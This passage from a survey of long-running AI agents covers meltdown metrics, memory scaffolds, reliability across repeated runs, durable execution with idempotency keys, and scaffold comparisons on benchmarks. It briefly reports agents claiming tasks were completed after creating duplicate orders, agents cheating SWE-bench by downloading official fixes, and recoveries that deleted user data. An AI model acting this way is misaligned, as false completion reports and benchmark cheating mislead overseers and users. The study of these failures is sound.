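Agents on long tasks sometimes lose the thread completely, as the shopkeeping agents in Vending-Bench did. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown and try to detect it from the mix of tools an agent uses. For each group of five consecutive tool calls, they calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the calls that used tool i. The entropy is 0 if all five calls used the same tool and 2.32 bits if they used five different ones. A meltdown starts when H rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

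By this measure, DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. No other model exceeded 4% at any length. Yet these two models had the highest partial-credit scores on the longest tasks. The researchers attribute this to strong models attempting ambitious strategies that sometimes get out of control.

A simpler explanation is that the measure picks up ordinary work. Five calls to three different tools can reach at most 1.52 bits, while five calls to four tools reach 1.92, so the threshold amounts to using at least four different tools in five calls. An agent working sensibly can meet that condition by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests. An agent that reads the same file five times scores zero. The measure would also miss the Vending-Bench agent that kept answering that its business no longer existed, because that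 agent had stopped using tools.

Khanal and colleagues set the threshold using 1,590 runs on short tasks. They left for future work the task of checking it against runs that people had labelled as meltdowns, so nobody knows how many of the flagged agents were really confused. The 19% figure is better evidence that agents used varied tools than that they collapsed.

They also found that, as tasks got longer, a larger share of runs ended before the agent had finished even the first part. That share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Many long runs failed near the start, so small errors had not had much time to build up.

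### Why a scratchpad failed and a better memory helped

The scratchpad scaffold let the agent save notes with a special tool and included all of them in every later call. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the scratchpad did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58. The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but several of the differences are 0.03 or less and could be due to chance.

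Both scaffolds already gave the model the history of the run, so the notes probably repeated much of what it already had, while writing them took up steps and rereading them took up tokens. This result is not evidence against the progress files in Anthropic's coding scaffold, because those files replace history that the next session doesn't receive.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, found large gains from a more organised memory. One of their tests simulates a courier planning deliveries across a city with deadlines and limited resources, scored by hourly profit. With GPT-5 mini in a ReAct loop, replacing a simple memory with MemoryBank raised the average profit over three runs from 8.54 to 30.67. The same change raised it from 6.18 to 26.78 in a scaffold that plans before acting.

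The two studies differ in what the memory contained and what it was compared with. In Khanal's scaffold, the model chose what to write down and saw all its notes at every step. The successful memories in *AgentSpec* gave the model compact guidance for its next decision, while those that returned raw observations or fragments of earlier activity helped much less. The courier simulation also relies heavily on keeping track of a changing situation. Memory helped less consistently in short grid puzzles.

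The comparison in *AgentSpec* started from an agent that already had a simple memory, so it shows that a good memory can beat a poor one, but not how much either improves on having none. The profit figures come only from GPT-5 mini, with three runs of each set-up. *AgentSpec* also ran the courier test with other models, and the open model Qwen-27B did well with MemoryBank too.

### Is reliability rising as fast as capability?

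Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, five times each. One of the measures is the consistency of the outcome:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

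where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that passes a task in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four passes out of five score only 0.36.

The overall reliability score combines an agent's consistency, how well it copes with changes such as tool failures or a reworded request, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over the two years, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer rules, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

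Part of this gap depends on how consistency is defined. The consistency score also rewards an agent for taking the same actions in the same order and using similar amounts of computing each time. An agent that reaches the right answer through different steps loses points, even though many users would not mind. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

A larger set of repeated runs gives a more favourable picture of the newest models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the agent had made exactly the right changes to the company's records. The table shows six of the models:

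| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 285 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, average success doubled and the number of tasks passed every time more than tripled. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than GPT-5.4 in both success and failure. Its average success was lower, but it passed 103 more tasks every time. It failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Kimi K3 passed the most tasks at least once, but it passed only one in seven of those every time.

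In Li and colleagues' tests, reliability rose faster than average success between some models, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress in reliability. But the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was less reliable than GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors as failures, so one fault in the service could spoil a perfect score. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a company could not rely on error messages to find these failures.

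Training can improve consistency directly. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B with rewards for correct results in their test environment, which raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no clear difference between the original and trained models when each had five attempts, and almost no difference with 20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

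Other results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its consistency depends on the task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), it ran a set of 50 short desktop tasks five times and scored between 87.6% and 91.6%, and three of the five scores were identical. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave agents the much harder task of reconstructing electronic circuits from experiments on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on only 5 of 18 tasks, or 7 when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Without that guidance, its two scores on a task differed by an average of 15 percentage points.

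The business tasks took four to nine actions on average, far fewer than building an application or a compiler. Repeating those longer projects is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, researchers would need 29 successes in a row. Those runs would cost $5,800 for Rajasekaran's game maker, at $200 each, and about $580,000 for Carlini's compiler.

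## Tasks that wait for weeks: crashes, retries and a changing world

A job with as few actions as those business tasks can still last for weeks if the agent has to wait for people. Its program will probably stop during that time, because a server restarts or an engineer installs an update. Engineers have long had methods for resuming interrupted programs, and now apply these methods to agents.

### An agent that orders parts

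*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks the procurement manager to approve the price, which may take two days. It then places the order and tracks it for the three weeks until the goods arrive.

The agent is idle for most of this time, so keeping its program running makes little sense. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes agents that shut down while they wait and start again when a message arrives or at a scheduled time. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 run at any moment. But each shutdown erases whatever the program held only in working memory.

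Prakash's remedy is durable execution. The software that runs the agent records the result of every step involving the outside world in an event log. The log is append-only, so the software adds entries but never changes old ones. After a crash, the program recovers through replay: it starts again from the beginning, but any step with a logged result returns that result instead of running again.

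Suppose the process dies just after sending an order for 500 parts, before it has recorded the supplier's reply:

| Step | Result in the log | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Get quotes | Supplier A $4.00, supplier B $4.60 | Returns the logged result |
| Ask the model to choose | Supplier A, 500 parts | Returns the logged result |
| Ask the manager | Approved at $4.00 | Returns the logged result |
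| Send the order | None | Runs again |

The supplier now has two orders for 500 parts. The log cannot prevent this because it lacks a result both when the order was never sent and when the supplier accepted it. Temporal's *Activity Definition*, a documentation page from a company that makes durable execution software, gives the example of a customer charged twice. Temporal guarantees that the program will register each step's completion exactly once, but the step itself may run several times.

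Replay also depends on a program doing the same thing each time it runs, but a language model may give a different answer. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore recommends logging every model output as well as every tool response. Without the second entry in the table, the model might choose supplier B after the restart, even though the manager had approved supplier A's price.

Saving each step also avoids a lot of repeated work. Abnormal's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes an email-security agent that used to restart its whole investigation after a failed run. If each call had a 1% chance of failing, a 50-call run that restarted after every failure would need about 65 calls on average, compared with 51 if it kept its progress. A 300-call run would need about 1,940 instead of 303.

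### The request key

Amazon Web Services' *Idempotency and retries* describes two ways to handle an interrupted step. By default, the software runs the step again, so the step runs at least once. Developers can also have the software report an error instead of repeating the step. With all retries switched off, the agent cannot order twice, but it may not have ordered at all, so somebody has to ask the supplier.

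A request key makes retrying an order safe. The agent's software attaches a unique code to the order and sends the same code with every retry. The supplier's system stores the codes it has received and does not create another order when a code arrives again. Engineers call the code an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The key must stay the same across retries. AWS warns developers to create it inside a logged step, because a random key created elsewhere would change on replay and the supplier would treat the retry as a new order. The key must also differ between orders. If the software computed the key from the order's contents, next month's order for the same 500 parts would look like a duplicate. Temporal suggests combining the run and step identifiers to form the key, which avoids both problems.

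The supplier has to support keys and remember them for long enough. An agent that resumes after weeks may find that its key has expired. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), an expired key does not make it safe to send the request again.

### How often agents act twice

Most of this advice comes from builders describing their own designs, and several of them sell the software. Tests on simulated services provide firmer evidence about the risk. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine models tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases, and made requests fail in various ways over 25,930 runs. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates:

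| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out after the agent had stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of these runs. In the second case, the check found nothing because the request was still on its way.

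Li proved that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose one order is lost for good and another will reach the supplier in an hour. Every check during that hour gives the same answer in both cases, so an agent that replaces the lost order within the hour will also duplicate the late one. Waiting is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced the right result in 84% of runs. Offering keys did so in 92%, and those runs took less than a simulated minute on average.

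Checking can even do harm if agents trust it too much. For actions without keys, the strongest models created duplicates in about 30% of runs when they could look up the result, but in only 13% when they could not, because without a lookup they usually asked a person.

In one part of the study, offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across all the kinds of failure tested. The choice of scaffold made little difference, but when software below the model silently retried failed requests, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Durable execution also retries by default, so it is risky for any action without a key. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their reports could not be relied on to reveal the damage.

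Keys help only if the service recognises them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 workflows in which the reply to a successful request was lost. Simple retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and adding keys reduced this only to 45%. Only three of the workflows used services that supported keys, and those three had no duplicates.

It is also safer for the scaffold to create the key than the model. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a pilot with 17 failed runs in which a small open model gave a new identifier to an action it was repeating. Li's models nearly always kept the old key, but most were much stronger and they had to repeat a single request, whereas the model in the pilot was rewriting a piece of code.

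### Managed Agents: moving the log out of the container

Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, Managed Agents, originally put each agent in one container, an isolated environment on a server. The container held the session's log, the agent loop, and the files and commands that Claude worked with. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. If it stopped responding, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the loop had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container was offline. To find out, they had to open a command shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data.

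Anthropic then separated the three parts. The log now has its own durable storage. The loop runs outside the container and writes each event to the log, so nothing in the loop has to survive a crash. The container only runs code and stores working files, and the loop calls it like any other tool.

If the purchasing agent's container dies while the agent is comparing quotes in a spreadsheet, the loop receives an error and passes it to Claude. If Claude retries, the service can start a new container from a standard recipe. Files that were only in the old container are presumably gone. If the loop dies instead, the service starts a new one with the session's identifier. The new loop fetches the log and continues from the last event.

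Gauvin (2026), in *Bringing more agent harnesses and frameworks to Cloudflare, starting with Flue*, describes a similar arrangement, in which one process can pick up another's log after a crash. Both designs still risk a duplicate order, because if the last event in the log is a request to send the order, the new loop cannot determine whether the supplier received it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, blocks automatic replay in such cases until there is enough evidence of what happened.

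Anthropic reports that the typical wait for a session's first output fell by about 60%, because sessions no longer wait for a container they may not need. It does not report how many sessions failed before and after the change, so the design is the only reason given to expect better reliability.

### A complete log and an incomplete input

Even if the log contains everything that happened, three weeks of quotes, emails and delivery notices may not fit into the model's input, and a summary may omit the manager's conditions. With Managed Agents, the loop can reread the events logged just before the approval, but only if the scaffold or the model detects that something is missing.

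The code that selects the input can also have bugs. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that sessions resumed after more than an hour would start faster. The scaffold was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later.

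Giving the model the entire history can cause different mistakes. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, write that agents resumed after several days often "remember" approvals that nobody gave. They provide no data, and they work at Google and are promoting its development kit. They recommend storing the state of the task separately from the conversation. The purchasing software could keep the manager's approval in its own field and send an order only if that field is filled.

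### What replay cannot correct

Replay restores what the agent knew before the interruption, even if the facts have since changed. In a test described in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of at least 100. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When they asked about an order of 60, the agent relied on the old figure in its history and answered that the order did not qualify.

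The purchasing agent has the same problem if supplier A raises its price while the manager is deciding, or if a colleague buys the parts elsewhere. The scaffold should check again just before it sends the order. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish checking whether a record has changed at all from checking whether the facts that matter for the action have changed. A new telephone number for the supplier should not stop the order, but a new price should. If the price rises after the check, the order could still go through at the higher price, unless the supplier's system lets the order set a maximum price of $4.00.

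Engineers may also update the scaffold during those three weeks. Replay matches the program's steps to the results in the log, so if a new version adds a credit check before the manager's approval, an order already under way has no result for that step. Replay may then stop with an error or, in a badly designed system, match a result to the wrong step. One solution is to let existing orders finish on the old version. If engineers also switch to a new model, it may continue mistakes the old model left in the log, as some models did in the simulated investment fund.

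When a system restores a saved plan after a crash, it also restores any errors in the plan. If the model mistook the price of a box for the price of a single part, the plan will still contain that mistake after every restart.

Agents can also make new mistakes while they recover. Trofimov and Novikov studied this in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email and payment apps. The failures came from the agents' own code. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 pieces of code that had failed after at least one request to change data. From a sample of 200, they estimated that about a quarter of the recoveries caused lasting harm, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 34%.

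Of the 30 harmful recoveries behind that estimate, 20 repeated an earlier action. The other ten deleted users' data or did something wrong for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Even keys based on the contents of each request would have fully prevented at most two of those ten. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during a recovery and comparing the result with the original task. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involved models released in 2026, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

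## One model in several scaffolds: how much the scaffold matters

Few of the projects described so far show how much of their success came from the scaffold, because their builders rarely ran the same model in a different scaffold. The simulated football club was an exception, and the scaffold mattered more there than the choice between two related models. Several groups have since tested the same model in different scaffolds on larger sets of tasks. Their results range from no measurable difference to a gap of nearly 48 percentage points for one model.

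### METR's comparison of time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, is known for a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, t the human time and b the steepness of the curve, then

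chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, an agent would complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also averages over uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

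The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, the plain ReAct loop and Triframe. At each step in Triframe, an adviser subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action. Some readers suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared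 the results with its existing results for Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

It tested the differences with a bootstrap, which recalculates the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equal. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

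METR checked whether the product scaffolds had run out of tokens. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whatever the scaffold. Because Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by the limit, METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. Judging by the logs, Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering further help.

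The test does not prove that the scaffolds are equal, since METR does not say how large a difference it could have missed. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in that scaffold. Preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the baseline for each product scaffold was the stronger of METR's two.

### A leaderboard where scaffolds explain more than models

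Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. They analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of benchmarks. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a general scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code, and in another designed for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents use the code from scientific papers to reproduce their results, changing the scaffold sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals about two years of progress.

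To compare the influence of scaffolds and models, they started with a regression that included neither:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a × log(cost) + benchmark effect + error

The left side gives more weight to a gain near the top of the scale, such as from 94% to 95%, than to one in the middle. Cost and benchmark alone accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then separately tried adding an effect for each model and an effect for each scaffold, and the scaffold effects improved the fit more.

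Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which weakens the comparison. Including the benchmark effect first prevents an easy benchmark from making its scaffold look good, but the comparison still favours scaffolds because the regression can fit a specialised scaffold's effect to its single benchmark, while each model gets one effect across all benchmarks. If a model is strong at coding and weak at web browsing, its effect reflects only the average. The cost term may also absorb part of the advantage of expensive models.

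Gundlach and colleagues stress that the result also depends on the general scaffold used as the baseline. That scaffold was poor for some kinds of work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores from the same leaderboard for SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for repairing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. For o4-mini the gap was nearly 48 points. Gaps this large show how much a badly suited scaffold can lower a model's score, but not how much a good scaffold improves on a plain loop with suitable tools.

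### Large gaps in smaller experiments

A controlled experiment avoids many of the leaderboard's problems by giving every model the same tasks in every scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models this way on 139 questions from the research benchmark GAIA, each attempted three times. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one had the model write a complete plan before it acted. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater but 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a technical fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

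ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds: a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two had identical tools and multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools could explain much of the gap between them and ReAct. The effect of structure was clearer for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested. When it had to write a plan first, it answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly, 23 percentage points below its best result. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so scaffolds that imposed planning may have helped more than they would in normal use.

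*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger gap on a corrected version of CORE-Bench with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in CORE-Agent, a scaffold associated with the benchmark, and 94.9% in Codex with the same reasoning setting. But Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved every task, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code.

The logs show that GPT-5.4's method changed with the scaffold. It read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across all the models, reading a figure worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite a broken program from scratch. Rewriting succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for finding and fixing the fault.

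For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task had at least one scaffold in which the model solved it. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds alter which tasks a model can solve, but three attempts in the same scaffold (pass@3) might have achieved as much. Opus 4.5 failed 18%, 18% and 10% of the tasks in its three scaffolds. If those failures were random and independent, all three attempts would fail on about 0.3% of tasks, or 0.1 tasks out of 39. A perfect combined score would therefore be expected even if no scaffold suited particular tasks better than the others. To benefit from combining scaffolds, a user would also need a way to know which one had produced the right answer.

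*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer jobs, such as building a board game in five stages. The jobs took about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. That is a gain of 20.5 percentage points, or about 40% of the original score (the paper reports it as 20.5%). GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's equivalent.

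METR had tested the same Claude model in Claude Code and found no such advantage. The *AgencyBench* comparison covered only 10 scenarios and gave no margins of error, so chance may have enlarged the gain. *AgencyBench* also had a simulated user who listed the unmet requirements when an agent's work fell short and let it try again. This is closer to how people use Claude Code than METR's tests are.

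### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

An agent's results vary even when nothing changes, so a gap between two scaffolds needs a comparison with a plain repeat. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks whose outcome changed between two runs was typically:

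| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No scaffold was consistently better across the models. Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were under 5 points, with 90% confidence.

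The study also shows that small tests can miss real differences. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, whereas with 445 tasks, a real difference of 5 points would be significant four times out of five. CORE-Bench has only 39 tasks, so its results can establish a 44-point gap, but not the gap of about 5 points between Opus 4.6's 92.3% in Claude Code and a score of 97%.

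A few combinations did produce real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode on the easier tasks, probably because OpenCode does not ask the model to continue a response that hits the length limit. On the hardest tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

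Costs differed much more than accuracy did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in accuracy. One reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, where it took 141 steps compared with 104 in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) reports the same contrast between cost and accuracy for two other models. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while success rates differed by no more than 8 points.

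This accounts for much of the disagreement between METR and the leaderboard analysis. METR gave each model a fixed, generous budget and measured how difficult a task it could complete, while Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy at a given cost. A scaffold that wastes three quarters of its tokens would score nearly as well as any other on the first kind of test but very badly on the second.

### Fit between model and scaffold

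On harder tasks, the choice can change accuracy a great deal as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line jobs with a limit of eight hours each. These are the success rates for three of the models:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% | 11% |
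| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% | 17% |
| Pi | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% | 29% |
| The maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49% | 56% | not tested |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but trails it by 30 points in Pi. A lead that small could be chance, since each combination of model and scaffold had only one scored run per task. Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in Pi is much harder to attribute to chance.

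Records from this and the study's other benchmarks suggest that specific features of the scaffolds affected results. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a last command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra rarely needed the scaffold to set limits because it set its own on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending a request to edit a file without including the new text. When a response hits the length limit, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. This kept 100 runs from ending, and 48 of them earned at least partial credit.

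A scaffold therefore helps most when it catches mistakes that the particular model tends to make. Models do not always perform best in their own maker's scaffold. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. Spending more did not help either, since GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task than in Pi at $4.66.

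### Do stronger models need less help?

If better models make fewer mistakes, they should depend less on the scaffold. Anthropic's removal of scaffold parts for newer models fits that expectation. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) found some support for it in tests by the software company Ramp, which ran each coding model in its own scaffold and in a generic one with only a command line. In the generic scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8. One exception was Muse Wonder, which lost only 0.8 points although it ranks slightly below Terra on the general intelligence index micjm used.

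Starace had predicted the same trend before running the GAIA experiment, and the results confirmed only half of it. Leaving out the runs with the technical fault, the gaps between each Claude model's best and worst scaffold were:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

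The strongest model hardly needed a good scaffold for the easier questions but gained the most from one on the harder ones, though the same doubt about the tools applies. Rajasekaran had a similar experience with a separate evaluator. This suggests that better models still need a scaffold, but for harder tasks.

### Which of these tasks were long?

Much of this evidence comes from work that fits comfortably in one session:

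| Tasks | Typical length or limit | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | 6 to 22 tool calls, depending on the scaffold | 28 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 minutes | 44 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, hardest tasks | At least an hour of human work | 14 points |
| AgencyBench | About 90 tool calls and a million tokens | 24 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Up to eight hours of agent time | 27 points |
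| METR's tasks | Minutes to many hours of human work | Not significant |

GAIA provides almost no evidence about memory or lasting goals, because an agent that makes 20 tool calls rarely has to forget anything. CORE-Bench mainly tests how agents repair software and read results. The last three sets are more relevant, but their results conflict. Even their tasks end within hours, and none requires an agent to resume work a week later from a progress file.

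Liu and Han's work includes a small test of what happens when the context window fills. Unlike the other two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 runs on the hardest tasks overflowed the window, compared with at most one in either of the others. But most of those 11 runs were on tasks the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so shortening the history kept the agent working but did not often lead to a solution. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its window held only 20,000 tokens. This suggests that memory features matter once the work no longer fits in the window, and most benchmark tasks end before that point.

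METR (2026) acknowledged that, when it compared the scaffolds, its suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Repeating the comparison on those tasks would be a better test of whether elaborate scaffolds help with long work.

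### What a score measures

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If one laboratory reports 60% for its model in Pi and another reports 57% for a different model in OpenHands, readers can't tell from those scores which model is better. Running both models in the same scaffold removes that difference, but the comparison may still be unfair because the scaffold may suit one model better. Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing scaffolds according to the leaderboard's purpose: the scaffold customers will use if the aim is to predict how a product will perform, or the best result from several scaffolds if the aim is to find the most a model can do.

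For that second purpose, a result in a weak scaffold gives only a lower bound. GPT-5.4's 51.3% in CORE-Agent would have badly understated its ability to reproduce research. This matters for safety tests because somebody can write a better scaffold after a model's release and give the model abilities that the original test missed. Starace notes that METR accordingly treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

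Taking a model's best score from several scaffolds can overstate its ability. If five equally good scaffolds each have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be almost 5 points too high on average. METR avoids this by choosing a scaffold on a small set of development tasks and measuring the horizon on others. Cheating can also inflate a score. When Liu and Han first gave agents internet access, the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those results and cut off the connection.

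Even a careful swap tests only how well an already trained model uses each scaffold. Mu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separates two quantities that such a test combines:

result = best performance possible in the scaffold − the model's shortfall from it

A new scaffold that allows better performance may still do worse in a comparison, because the model has learned habits that suit the old scaffold. On a set of small web-browsing tasks, Mu trained the model further in each new scaffold that had done worse, and all of them then outperformed the original.

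## Models trained to manage their own context

Like Mu, developers of coding agents train models to suit the scaffold they will run in. Among other skills, they train the models to decide what to keep when the context window fills. If models can learn that, they might also learn the scaffold's other jobs, and long tasks might need scaffolds only until models are trained to do those jobs themselves.

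### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

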